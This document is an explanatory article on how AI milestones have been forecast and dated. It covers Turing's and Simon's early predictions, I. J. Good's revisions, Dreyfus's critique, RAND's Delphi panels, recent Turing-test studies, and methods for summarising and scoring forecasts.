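# AI milestones in technology forecasts and foresight timelines

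## What are AI milestones, and how do forecasts and foresight exercises use them?

An AI milestone is a specific achievement in artificial intelligence that can be dated, such as beating the world chess champion. Since the 1950s, researchers, professional forecasters and government planners have predicted when milestones will be reached and used past ones as evidence of how fast machines are improving.

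Chess has served both as a forecasting target and as a measure of AI progress. Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, printed an address that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, had given to American operations researchers in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces its forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer came close by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project. Many people already saw the match as a symbolic test of whether supercomputers were catching up with human intelligence, according to the same history.

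Writers on AI policy still argue this way. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students, as evidence of rapid progress. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) relies partly on a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For software engineering tasks at about 50% success, the time horizon rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

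How far such evidence generalizes depends on the task the machine performed. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions a second, but nobody could predict from its victory when a computer would fold laundry or translate a novel. The Government Office for Science similarly warns that the task-length figures describe one type of task at partial reliability and do not imply equal autonomy on other tasks.

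### Forecasts and foresight exercises

A forecast is a statement of when something will happen, or of how probable it is. A timeline is a set of expected dates for one or more milestones. A foresight exercise is an organised study of possible futures, meant to guide policy or research, and it may contain no milestone dates.

Writers have never used "forecasting" and "foresight" quite this consistently. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, an early exercise at the American research institute RAND Corporation, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used "forecasting" for mapping possible futures and "predicting" for naming a single one. Their "forecasting" is therefore close to what many people now call foresight. In *Foresight*, Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024) describe a gradual move from prediction, which dominated from the 1950s to the 1970s, towards exploring several open futures. They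 also note that "forecasting" and "foresight" still mean the same thing in many parts of the world.

The British exercise illustrates the exploratory approach with five scenarios for 2030. In the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, and in the fastest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The exercise fixes the year and varies what AI can do by then, whereas a forecast estimates when AI will reach a given milestone. It does not assess how likely each scenario is, on the ground that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by more data or calculation. Hobbs and colleagues also assign no probabilities to their four scenarios for 2030, which range from a plateau at roughly the level of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass human abilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

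The design of the British scenarios is a better reason for withholding probabilities than uncertainty alone. An unsure forecaster can still spread the probability widely, and an official with money for only one contingency plan would like to know which future is likelier. But the scenarios leave out any response by the UK government, because officials are supposed to try out responses on them, so any probability would describe a world that readers are expected to change. The scenarios also overlap, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of all five, so their percentages would not need to add up to 100.

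Other foresight exercises do give dates. Japan has run national surveys since the early 1970s, asking experts when they expect each of a long list of technical developments to happen. In *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda reports one practitioner's view that the surveys matter less for getting the dates right than for showing researchers which direction to take. On that view, the dates are partly targets, which may be more likely to be met if they attract money and people.

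Gordon and Helmer had faced a version of this as an objection that no one can make an honest forecast if publishing it changes the outcome. They answered that one can. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after someone has publicly announced a probability of *x*. As long as *f* varies smoothly, there is at least one value *x*₀ for which *f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀, and a forecaster who announces *x*₀ has taken the effect of the announcement into account. Finding *x*₀ in practice is harder, because it requires knowing how governments and laboratories will react.

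### What a date refers to

Even a precise forecast date is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies what must have happened by then. The date could refer to a first demonstration, when one machine performs the task under test conditions, to practical use, when the capability is good and cheap enough for somebody to rely on it, or to widespread use across an industry or a population. Deep Blue's victory was a demonstration, and IBM retired the machine to a museum soon afterwards. Chess computers were in practical use by 2010, when Veselin Topalov, that year's challenger for the world title, used an IBM supercomputer to prepare for his match. As an example of widespread use, IBM attributes India's later chess stars mainly to the wide availability of computer training.

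Gordon and Helmer's questionnaires mixed these meanings across items. Their automation panel gave dates for the "availability" of a machine that could score above 150 on IQ tests, but for the "widespread use" of teaching machines. Their science panel gave dates for the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting some hereditary defects. Gordon and Helmer later conceded that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that could only happen gradually. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has partly addressed this problem by asking its experts for two dates, one for technological realisation and one for application in society.

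*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked them all to use the same definition of feasibility. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. Under this definition, a milestone can be reached before anyone has demonstrated it.

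Some respondents probably did not follow the instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and both included the instruction. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are almost seventy years apart. One explanation they suggest is that people who read about occupations pictured employers actually replacing workers. If so, much of the gap has nothing to do with how fast respondents expected research to advance.

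### Where dates come from, and how to read them

The simplest source of a date is individual judgement, where one person, usually an expert, names a year, as Simon did. In a Delphi survey, organisers question a panel of anonymous experts over several rounds and show them the group's answers so that each can revise their own. Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured trend, such as the growth of time horizons, until it reaches the level the milestone requires. In a researcher survey, organisers question many people who work in the field, normally once. In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for a common list of questions, and the organisers score them as the outcomes become known. A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold, with or without dates. People often combine these methods. For example, Hobbs and colleagues used trend extrapolation to make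 their scenarios more concrete.

The usual summary of answers from a panel or survey is the median date, which divides the earlier half of the answers from the later half. The middle half of the answers fall between the lower and upper quartiles. For the item "reliable weather forecasts", Gordon and Helmer asked each panellist to spread probability over a series of future periods. From each reply they worked out the year by which the panellist gave the event a 50% chance of having happened. The median of those years was 1975, and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

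Suppose five experts answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2050 and "never". The median is 2035 and the quartiles are 2032 and 2050. If the fourth expert changes their answer to 2090, the upper quartile moves forty years later, but the median stays the same. This stability is useful because a list that includes "never" can't be averaged. But a reader who sees only the median can't tell how late the most doubtful experts' answers are.

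A quartile range measures disagreement between people, not each person's uncertainty. If five experts all answer 2035, the range is zero, even if none of them would be surprised by 2028 or 2060. To measure individual uncertainty, Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which respondents were 90% confident the event would have happened. That year was typically about 1.8 times as far off as the even-odds year, so someone who gave even odds at ten years would be 90% confident at about eighteen.

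Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a curve to each set, and averaged the curves. Their 50% year is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median of the individual answers. The span of years between 25% and 75% on that curve reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents. It is not a margin of error around the true date, because a whole field can make the same mistake.

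Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year at which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, answers to the first form gave a 50% date 17 years away, and answers to the second gave one 34 years away. The researchers do not know which form is more accurate and weighted the two equally, so the published date of 2047 is partly a compromise between them.

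### Deciding whether a forecast was right

To judge a forecast, someone must first decide whether the event has happened. Forecasters call this decision, made under stated rules, the resolution. It can be disputed even for a well-documented event such as a computer's victory at chess. Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* gives 11 May 1997 as the day a world champion lost a match to a computer, but Deep Blue had already won a single game against Kasparov under regular time controls in February 1996, before losing that match 4–2. Simon and Newell had forecast that a computer would *be* the champion unless the rules barred it from competition, and Kasparov kept his title after losing in 1997. A strict judge could argue that their forecast has never come true, or that the exception about the rules excuses it.

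Lenient scoring rules can also make forecasts look more accurate than they were. Yoda reports that Japanese reviewers counted between 66% and 73% of the topics in each of the first four national surveys as realised, but these figures include topics that were only partly realised.

The Brier score is the standard measure for forecasts that state a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% probability scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

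Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score as answering 50% to everything. Scores are comparable only when people have answered the same questions, since anyone can do well on a list of near-certainties.

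A median date alone is hard to score this way. It gives a 50% probability that the event will happen by that year, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not it does. Simon's chess forecast is even harder to score because he attached no probability to it. If he was 90% sure, his score is 0.81, which is very poor. If he thought the chance was one in five and wanted to make a point about the direction of research, it is 0.04. The event happened thirty years after his deadline, so it is fair to call the forecast far too early, and that counts against him to the extent that he meant it confidently. But one forecast doesn't show how good his judgement was in general, because careful forecasters are sometimes badly wrong about a single event and careless ones sometimes name the right year by luck.

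In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange a year after Kasparov's defeat, Simon called the chess forecast and the three he had made alongside it "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would make them again in an equivalent position. Testing that opinion would require many forecasts with stated probabilities and clear outcomes. Even a long list of forecasts may contain less information than it appears to, because AI milestones depend on many of the same things, such as the price of computing. A forecaster who underestimates the pace of progress can set twenty dates too late through that one mistake.

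## What did the first AI researchers predict, and on what grounds?

Seven years before Simon's chess forecast, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted how well computers would imitate people in conversation by 2000. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and then decides which is which.

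### Turing's forecast for 2000

Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits could be programmed to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes, compared with 50% by guessing. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

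The 70% figure only describes how far Turing thought machines would have come by 2000, although the organisers of a 2014 contest treated it as a pass mark. As Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, his standard for success was that interrogators make as many mistakes about the computer as they make about a man pretending to be a woman. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he told BBC listeners in 1952 that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand any chance in a more demanding test with no questions barred.

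Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his forecast, but he did estimate the resources required. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, thought that most of the capacity held visual memories, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹. Engineers could already build stores of 10⁷, and the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining task was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could write roughly 10⁹ digits in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹) if they never threw anything away. He assumed the fifty years rather than deriving them from this calculation, which would work equally well with six hundred people and five years. He wanted a quicker method,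 and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it.

No computer reached this level by 2000. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best evidence that one has done so since. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 five-minute games with American undergraduates and paid online participants, and told some of the AI models to play an introverted young person who used slang. Interrogators facing OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in this role picked out the real human only 27% of the time. Without the role, they did so 64% of the time, still below the 70% in Turing's forecast, although the undergraduates alone scored slightly above 70%.

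Turing's threshold is lower than it sounds. Interrogators correctly identified ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 77% of games. Some of those it fooled thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, but interrogators in the 1960s would hardly have expected an AI to be polite.

Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and interrogators identified the computer in 36 of 37 games, but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. Short time limits, which they suggested might explain other researchers' positive results, seem unlikely to be the main reason. Their interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games, and Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were right only 41% of the time about the newer GPT-5 after fifteen minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence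 in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with no time limit, in games that lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for accuracy only reaches about 68%. Temtsin and colleagues' result could differ because they used an older model or because they instructed it to write formally.

Turing's forecast therefore came true about 25 years late, and on much larger machines than he expected. Another model that did well in Jones and Bergen's games, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up over six thousand times the storage he allowed, though a smaller program might also do well in the games. His forecast about language has not come true, since people still contradict anyone who says that machines think.

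### Simon and Newell's four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell's chess forecast was one of four, all with a ten-year deadline. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The last prediction, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein give in full, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

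In the extracts in Conversable Economist, the main evidence for these predictions was the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs in elementary symbolic logic. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success. Simon also mentioned a program that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several that knew the rudiments of chess, and one that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. At the University of Illinois, a computer called ILLIAC composed music using Renaissance rules of counterpoint. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", but he thought that they and the speed of research, for which he gave no measurement, justified the ten-year dates.

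The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. The theorem prediction plausibly came true in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. One could object that a person had thought of the conjecture and that its importance was modest. Computers have since helped prove clearly important theorems, so the only remaining dispute is about when the prediction came true.

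The music prediction is too vague for anyone to date its fulfillment. Simon reported that a "competent judge" already found ILLIAC's output aesthetically interesting in 1957. He did not specify how many critics had to agree, or whether they should know that a computer had composed the music.

The psychology prediction has not come true, at least on a natural reading. It was based on Newell, Shaw and Simon's (1958) argument that a program can serve as a theory of how someone thinks because it yields exact predictions, such as which problems the person will solve and roughly how long each will take. Their approach became very influential in the study of problem solving, but most psychologists still state their theories in words or as statistical relationships.

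The speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. One of them, the mathematician Richard Bellman, offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism" in his *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*: "Never make negative predictions." Following it helps forecasters avoid being refuted, because a single success disproves the claim that machines will never do something. Someone who predicts that machines will do it can always ask for more time, unless the prediction includes a deadline, as Simon and Newell's did.

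### From chess to general intelligence

In the same speech, Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind can. This prediction follows from a checkers program or a theorem prover only if intelligence has a common core that such programs have begun to capture.

Many of the first AI researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other problems. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's description of this belief. The same idea appears in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), which presents the Logic Theorist as a way to learn how anyone solves difficult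 problems, from playing chess to understanding English prose.

The reasoning is roughly that people who play chess well use general abilities such as planning and judgement, so a machine that plays equally well must have them too. Every improvement in computer chess would then be progress towards a machine that can plan and judge in general. The claim about the machine is weak because a machine may win in some other way, as Deep Blue did with very fast search. Even the claim about people was open to doubt much earlier. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

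Turing was more cautious. He wrote that researchers could start with an abstract activity like chess, or could give a machine good sense organs and teach it English. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both. The systems that eventually did well at his imitation game learned from huge amounts of text, which is closer to teaching a machine English than to starting with chess.

A conversational milestone can mislead in the same way. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games, and they justified their verdicts far more often by the witness's style or manner. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests how humanlike a system seems, and that ignorance of some fact can now make a witness more convincing. A milestone is better evidence of general ability when the system that reaches it can also do many unrelated things. Separate programs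 for proving theorems and playing checkers don't amount to one machine that can do both, let alone the other things people can do.

### How I. J. Good changed his dates

Most early forecasters gave a date once. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave several, which Muehlhauser collected from the original publications.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
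| 1962 | A machine that could design a better machine, causing an "explosive development in science" | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", able to far surpass any person in all intellectual activities | More probably than not by the end of the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Good's 1959 estimate was conditional on someone building the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he explained how it might happen. He thought the hard part would be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the cost, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor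 of ten.

Between 1959 and 1970, his central date for the machine moved from 1979 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

Even a well-calibrated forecaster's predicted date moves later as early dates pass without the event, because the probability on those dates shifts to later ones. This explains little of the change in Good's forecast. Suppose he thought there was a two-thirds chance that the true time lay within his factor of 1½, and his probabilities followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The dates ruled out by 1970 would have carried only about 7% of the probability, and removing them moves the even-odds date later by about nine months. The other fourteen years must come from something else, such as discouraging results or a harder milestone, since an ultraintelligent machine is more than a useful artificial brain.

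Good deserves credit for revising his date in public and for giving ranges, but his revisions were too small. His 1970 range ended in 2004, when no such machine existed. He had just moved his central date by almost the full width of the 1959 range, which was a reason to be less sure of the new date. Yet he widened the range only from about seventeen years to twenty.

### Simon's "twenty years" and Minsky's "three to eight"

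Two of the best-known early predictions look different in context, though in one case the context changes less than it first appears to.

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do what it is *relatively* best at. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. He thought they would be only "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI.

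But comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and serves customers twice as fast. If there are too few machines to do both jobs, a sensible employer puts them on the accounts and leaves the customers to people. So the passage shows that Simon wasn't predicting that nobody would have a job by 1980. But he explicitly separated what was technologically possible from what would make economic sense, and his prediction of what machines would be *able* to do by 1980 was wrong.

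The other quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach. According to Darrach, Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this at the time, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Other researchers complained that Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations he never saw. The article also misnames Turing as "Ronald" and claims that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, though it could barely manage a straight corridor.

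The *Life* quotation is therefore too unreliable to cite as Minsky's forecast. But his later account of himself as a "realist" who agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years is harder to accept. The earliest remark of this kind by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, and the earliest endorsement by Minsky from 1981. In 1967, Minsky had written that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That prediction was less extreme than the three to eight years in the *Life* quotation, but it was still confident and much too early.

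### What other researchers expected

Simon, Good and Minsky were not a random sample of early AI researchers. Most early AI publications contain no forecast like theirs, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write one.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was among the cautious researchers who left a record of their views. In 1960 he argued for close partnership between people and computers, citing a US Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. If the partnership took five years to develop, that would leave fifteen years to use it, but Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but his proposal didn't depend on one, since the partnership would be worth having in either case.

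Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. He expected heuristic programming to produce remarkable advances within ten or twenty years, but no spectacular results in that time from simulated networks of nerve cells unless neurophysiology produced a breakthrough. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the day, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

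The first known survey dates from 1972. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Within the group, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later (figures are rounded). The median date therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. Michie apparently did not ask how confident they were.

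Nearly three-quarters of the respondents thought machines would take more than twenty years to match adult human intelligence, so by 1972 the famous optimists were in a minority. They may not always have been, since several years of disappointing results may have lowered expectations, and nobody had run a similar survey in 1960. The 27% who expected it within twenty years were wrong. Most of the 32% who expected it within fifty probably were too, unless the language models of 2022 count as matching adult intelligence.

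### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed early attack on the optimists. RAND hired him as a consultant to assess the AI research led by Newell and Simon, after a contact through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) traced the optimism to early successes combined with the belief that intelligent activities differ only in degree of complexity. Without that belief, success at a simple task is no evidence that the same methods will work on a hard one.

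In a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, *Fortune* magazine called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". People who commit it get a simple system to work and assume that they are already on the way to a useful thinking machine. The magazine blamed the "combinatorial explosion", which is easy to see in a game. If a player has about 30 possible moves each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. A program that looks eight moves ahead has to consider about 656 billion. A program that plays passably by looking a few moves ahead may therefore be far from playing well, even if it only needs to look twice as far ahead.

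Dreyfus went further and argued that existing computers could not, in principle, perform some activities. He named three human ways of processing information that programmers could not reproduce. One was "fringe consciousness", roughly the background awareness that draws a chess player's eye to the right part of the board. The others were the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and the ability to tolerate ambiguity, as people do when they understand a sentence from its context. He divided intelligent activity into four types and concluded that only two did not require these abilities. Significant progress on the other two, he argued, would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example.

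Newell and Simon strongly criticised Dreyfus's report. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky, wrote a long reply in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as proof that none could exist, and called his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess a muddle. At the 1961 panel, McCarthy had called Pierce's view of computing "static" because it relied on the machines and practices of the day. Muehlhauser, who read Dreyfus's report alongside the responses, found that AI researchers hardly engaged with it and often misrepresented it when they did.

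Events over the next decade or so supported Dreyfus's criticisms. He had listed translation among the areas where progress had stalled, and in 1966 an official American committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text. The government then cancelled its funding for the work. Programs that did well on simplified problems mostly failed on realistic ones. McCarthy himself said in 2006 that AI had turned out to be "harder than we thought". Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

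Papert's complaint about imagination has also held up. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with no obvious equivalent of fringe consciousness, so at least in chess a machine could do without what Dreyfus thought indispensable. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, reviewed the four areas Dreyfus had described as stalled: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He judged that neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following programmed rules, already outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. Gold-medal results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad have since weakened that exception.

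Whether neural networks vindicate Dreyfus depends on what he meant by a different sort of computer. If he meant different hardware, he was wrong, because neural networks run on digital computers. But Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the hand-written symbolic programs of his day, and on that reading he was much closer to right. Shannon had made a similar suggestion more carefully in 1961. He thought efficient machines for pattern recognition and translation might need a design in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple, describable function. This describes neural networks fairly well, although engineers implemented the design mainly in software.

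Dreyfus's objection is more useful for challenging a confident early date than for supporting a late one. It shows that a forecaster needs some evidence that the methods behind an early success will keep working on harder problems, but if those methods fail, it doesn't help estimate how long people will take to find better ones.

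## How did the first expert panels date machine intelligence?

In 1964, the year before Dreyfus's attack on the optimists, Gordon and Helmer published RAND's first large attempt to date future technology by pooling many experts' answers. They used the Delphi method, which Helmer and other RAND researchers had developed. Dayé (2018) traces the method to experiments in the early 1950s, in which logicians and mathematicians tested how well groups of experts could predict. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) describes a little-known project in which RAND researchers tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters. The researchers could check those forecasts within a day, which was impossible for forecasts about intelligent machines.

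The RAND researchers reasoned that experts are more likely than others to be right about their field, particularly when they agree. But in a meeting the loudest person may win the argument, and people dislike abandoning an opinion in front of their peers. Delphi therefore keeps the experts apart and anonymous. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the reasons behind the extreme answers.

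### Six panels and four rounds

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the physicist Dennis Gabor and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon and Helmer divided the respondents into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people per panel answered each one.

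The panellists supplied most of the events themselves. In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, panellists gave probabilities for each item, which Gordon and Helmer used to calculate its median and quartile dates. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. Gordon and Helmer considered these dates close enough to call a consensus. In the third round, they told panellists that the group expected reliable forecasts "not within 5 but within 35 years", and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why.

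Only ten of the 49 items reached a consensus so early. Gordon and Helmer asked again about some of the others, including the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities. The median for that item was 2050 in the second round and 2000 in the third. Before the fourth and last round, the panel read a minority's argument that this would take at least fifty years because research had barely begun and the public would resist, but the median still moved to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the item twice, so they couldn't tell how much of the change came from panellists changing their minds and how much came from the new wording.

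On questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. On the automation panel, which considered most of the AI items, it shrank only to 73%. Some of this convergence may have come from changes in membership rather than persuasion. Only about 15% of the automation panel answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one.

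### What the panels expected machines to do

The table gives the median dates for six items related to AI. Gordon and Helmer stated the 1990 date in their text and plotted the others on graphs, so the dates read from the graphs are approximate. They are consistent with Gordon and Helmer's list, which orders the items by median date.

| Item | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | About 1972 | Rough translation was in use by then. Consistently grammatical translation came more than forty years later. |
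| Automation of office work and services, displacing 25% of the workforce | About 1975 | This did not happen by 1975. Computers replaced many typists and clerks over the following decades. |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | About 1985 | Research programs could do this for some diseases in the 1970s. The public began using such tools widely only with the internet. |
| Widespread use of robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | About 1988 | Robot vacuum cleaners became popular after 2002. Robots that do general housework are still not in widespread use. |
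| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Language models reached this level in the 2020s, first on verbal questions. |
| Automated highways and adaptive car autopilots | About 2002 | Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Automated highways have not gone beyond trials. |

The translation and medical forecasts were on time only if read generously. The others were too early, mostly by decades. Six forecasts are a small sample, and a single mistaken belief could explain most of the errors.

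The same panel made better forecasts about machines that stored, sent and looked up information. It expected direct links from stores to banks for checking credit by about 1975, and automated searches of legal information by 1979 at the latest. American banks linked their credit-card authorisation centres by computer in 1973, and the legal database LEXIS opened to subscribers the same year. In 1964 engineers already knew in principle how to build such systems, but nobody knew how to make a machine understand a paragraph or tidy a room.

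The office item is hard to judge because "displacement" could mean unemployment or a move to another job. The panel expected serious unemployment. About a third thought social upheaval would follow, while the majority expected governments to prevent the worst with measures such as retraining. A recession raised American unemployment to about 8.5% in 1975, but the number of clerical jobs grew during the decade.

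Gordon and Helmer first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the replies were "never". They then replaced this with the question about an IQ test, which produced a median of 1995 and quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they added that "comprehending" the test only meant being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

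The added definition was an improvement, because a judge can apply it without deciding whether a machine truly understands anything. But the answers became less accurate, since the third-round range probably included the right date and the fourth-round range ended more than twenty years before it. The clarification made the task somewhat easier, which could justify an earlier median, but not such confidence that the machine would arrive by 2000.

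The panel also agreed unusually closely for an event so far away. Gordon and Helmer noticed that when the median was *x* years ahead, the quartiles typically fell at about ⅔*x* and 1⅔*x*. For an event expected in 26 years, that would put the quartiles at roughly 1981 and 2007, 26 years apart. The actual quartiles were 16 years apart, so a reader who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted this forecast more than most.

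Some of the panellists' reasons survive in the questionnaires. One argument for an early IQ machine was that researchers would solve general pattern recognition within twenty years, but computers could not reliably recognise ordinary objects in photographs until the 2010s. Panellists who doubted automated diagnosis argued that some symptoms could not be digitised, and that bacteria and viruses would keep adapting, so people would have to keep revising the standards for diagnosis. Those revisions would be extra work more than an obstacle, since human doctors also have to keep up with new diseases.

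### Did the translation forecast come true?

The two panels that considered translation had different wordings. The science panel dated "automated language translators" to about 1972. The automation panel's median date for a translator with "correct grammar" was between 1975 and 1979.

The science panel was right if a translator only has to be usable. In 1970, the US Air Force began using Systran to translate Russian technical documents. The output was rough, but it helped specialists who would otherwise have had nothing to read. Whether a translator is usable still depends on the user, as the official committee's pessimism in 1966 suggests.

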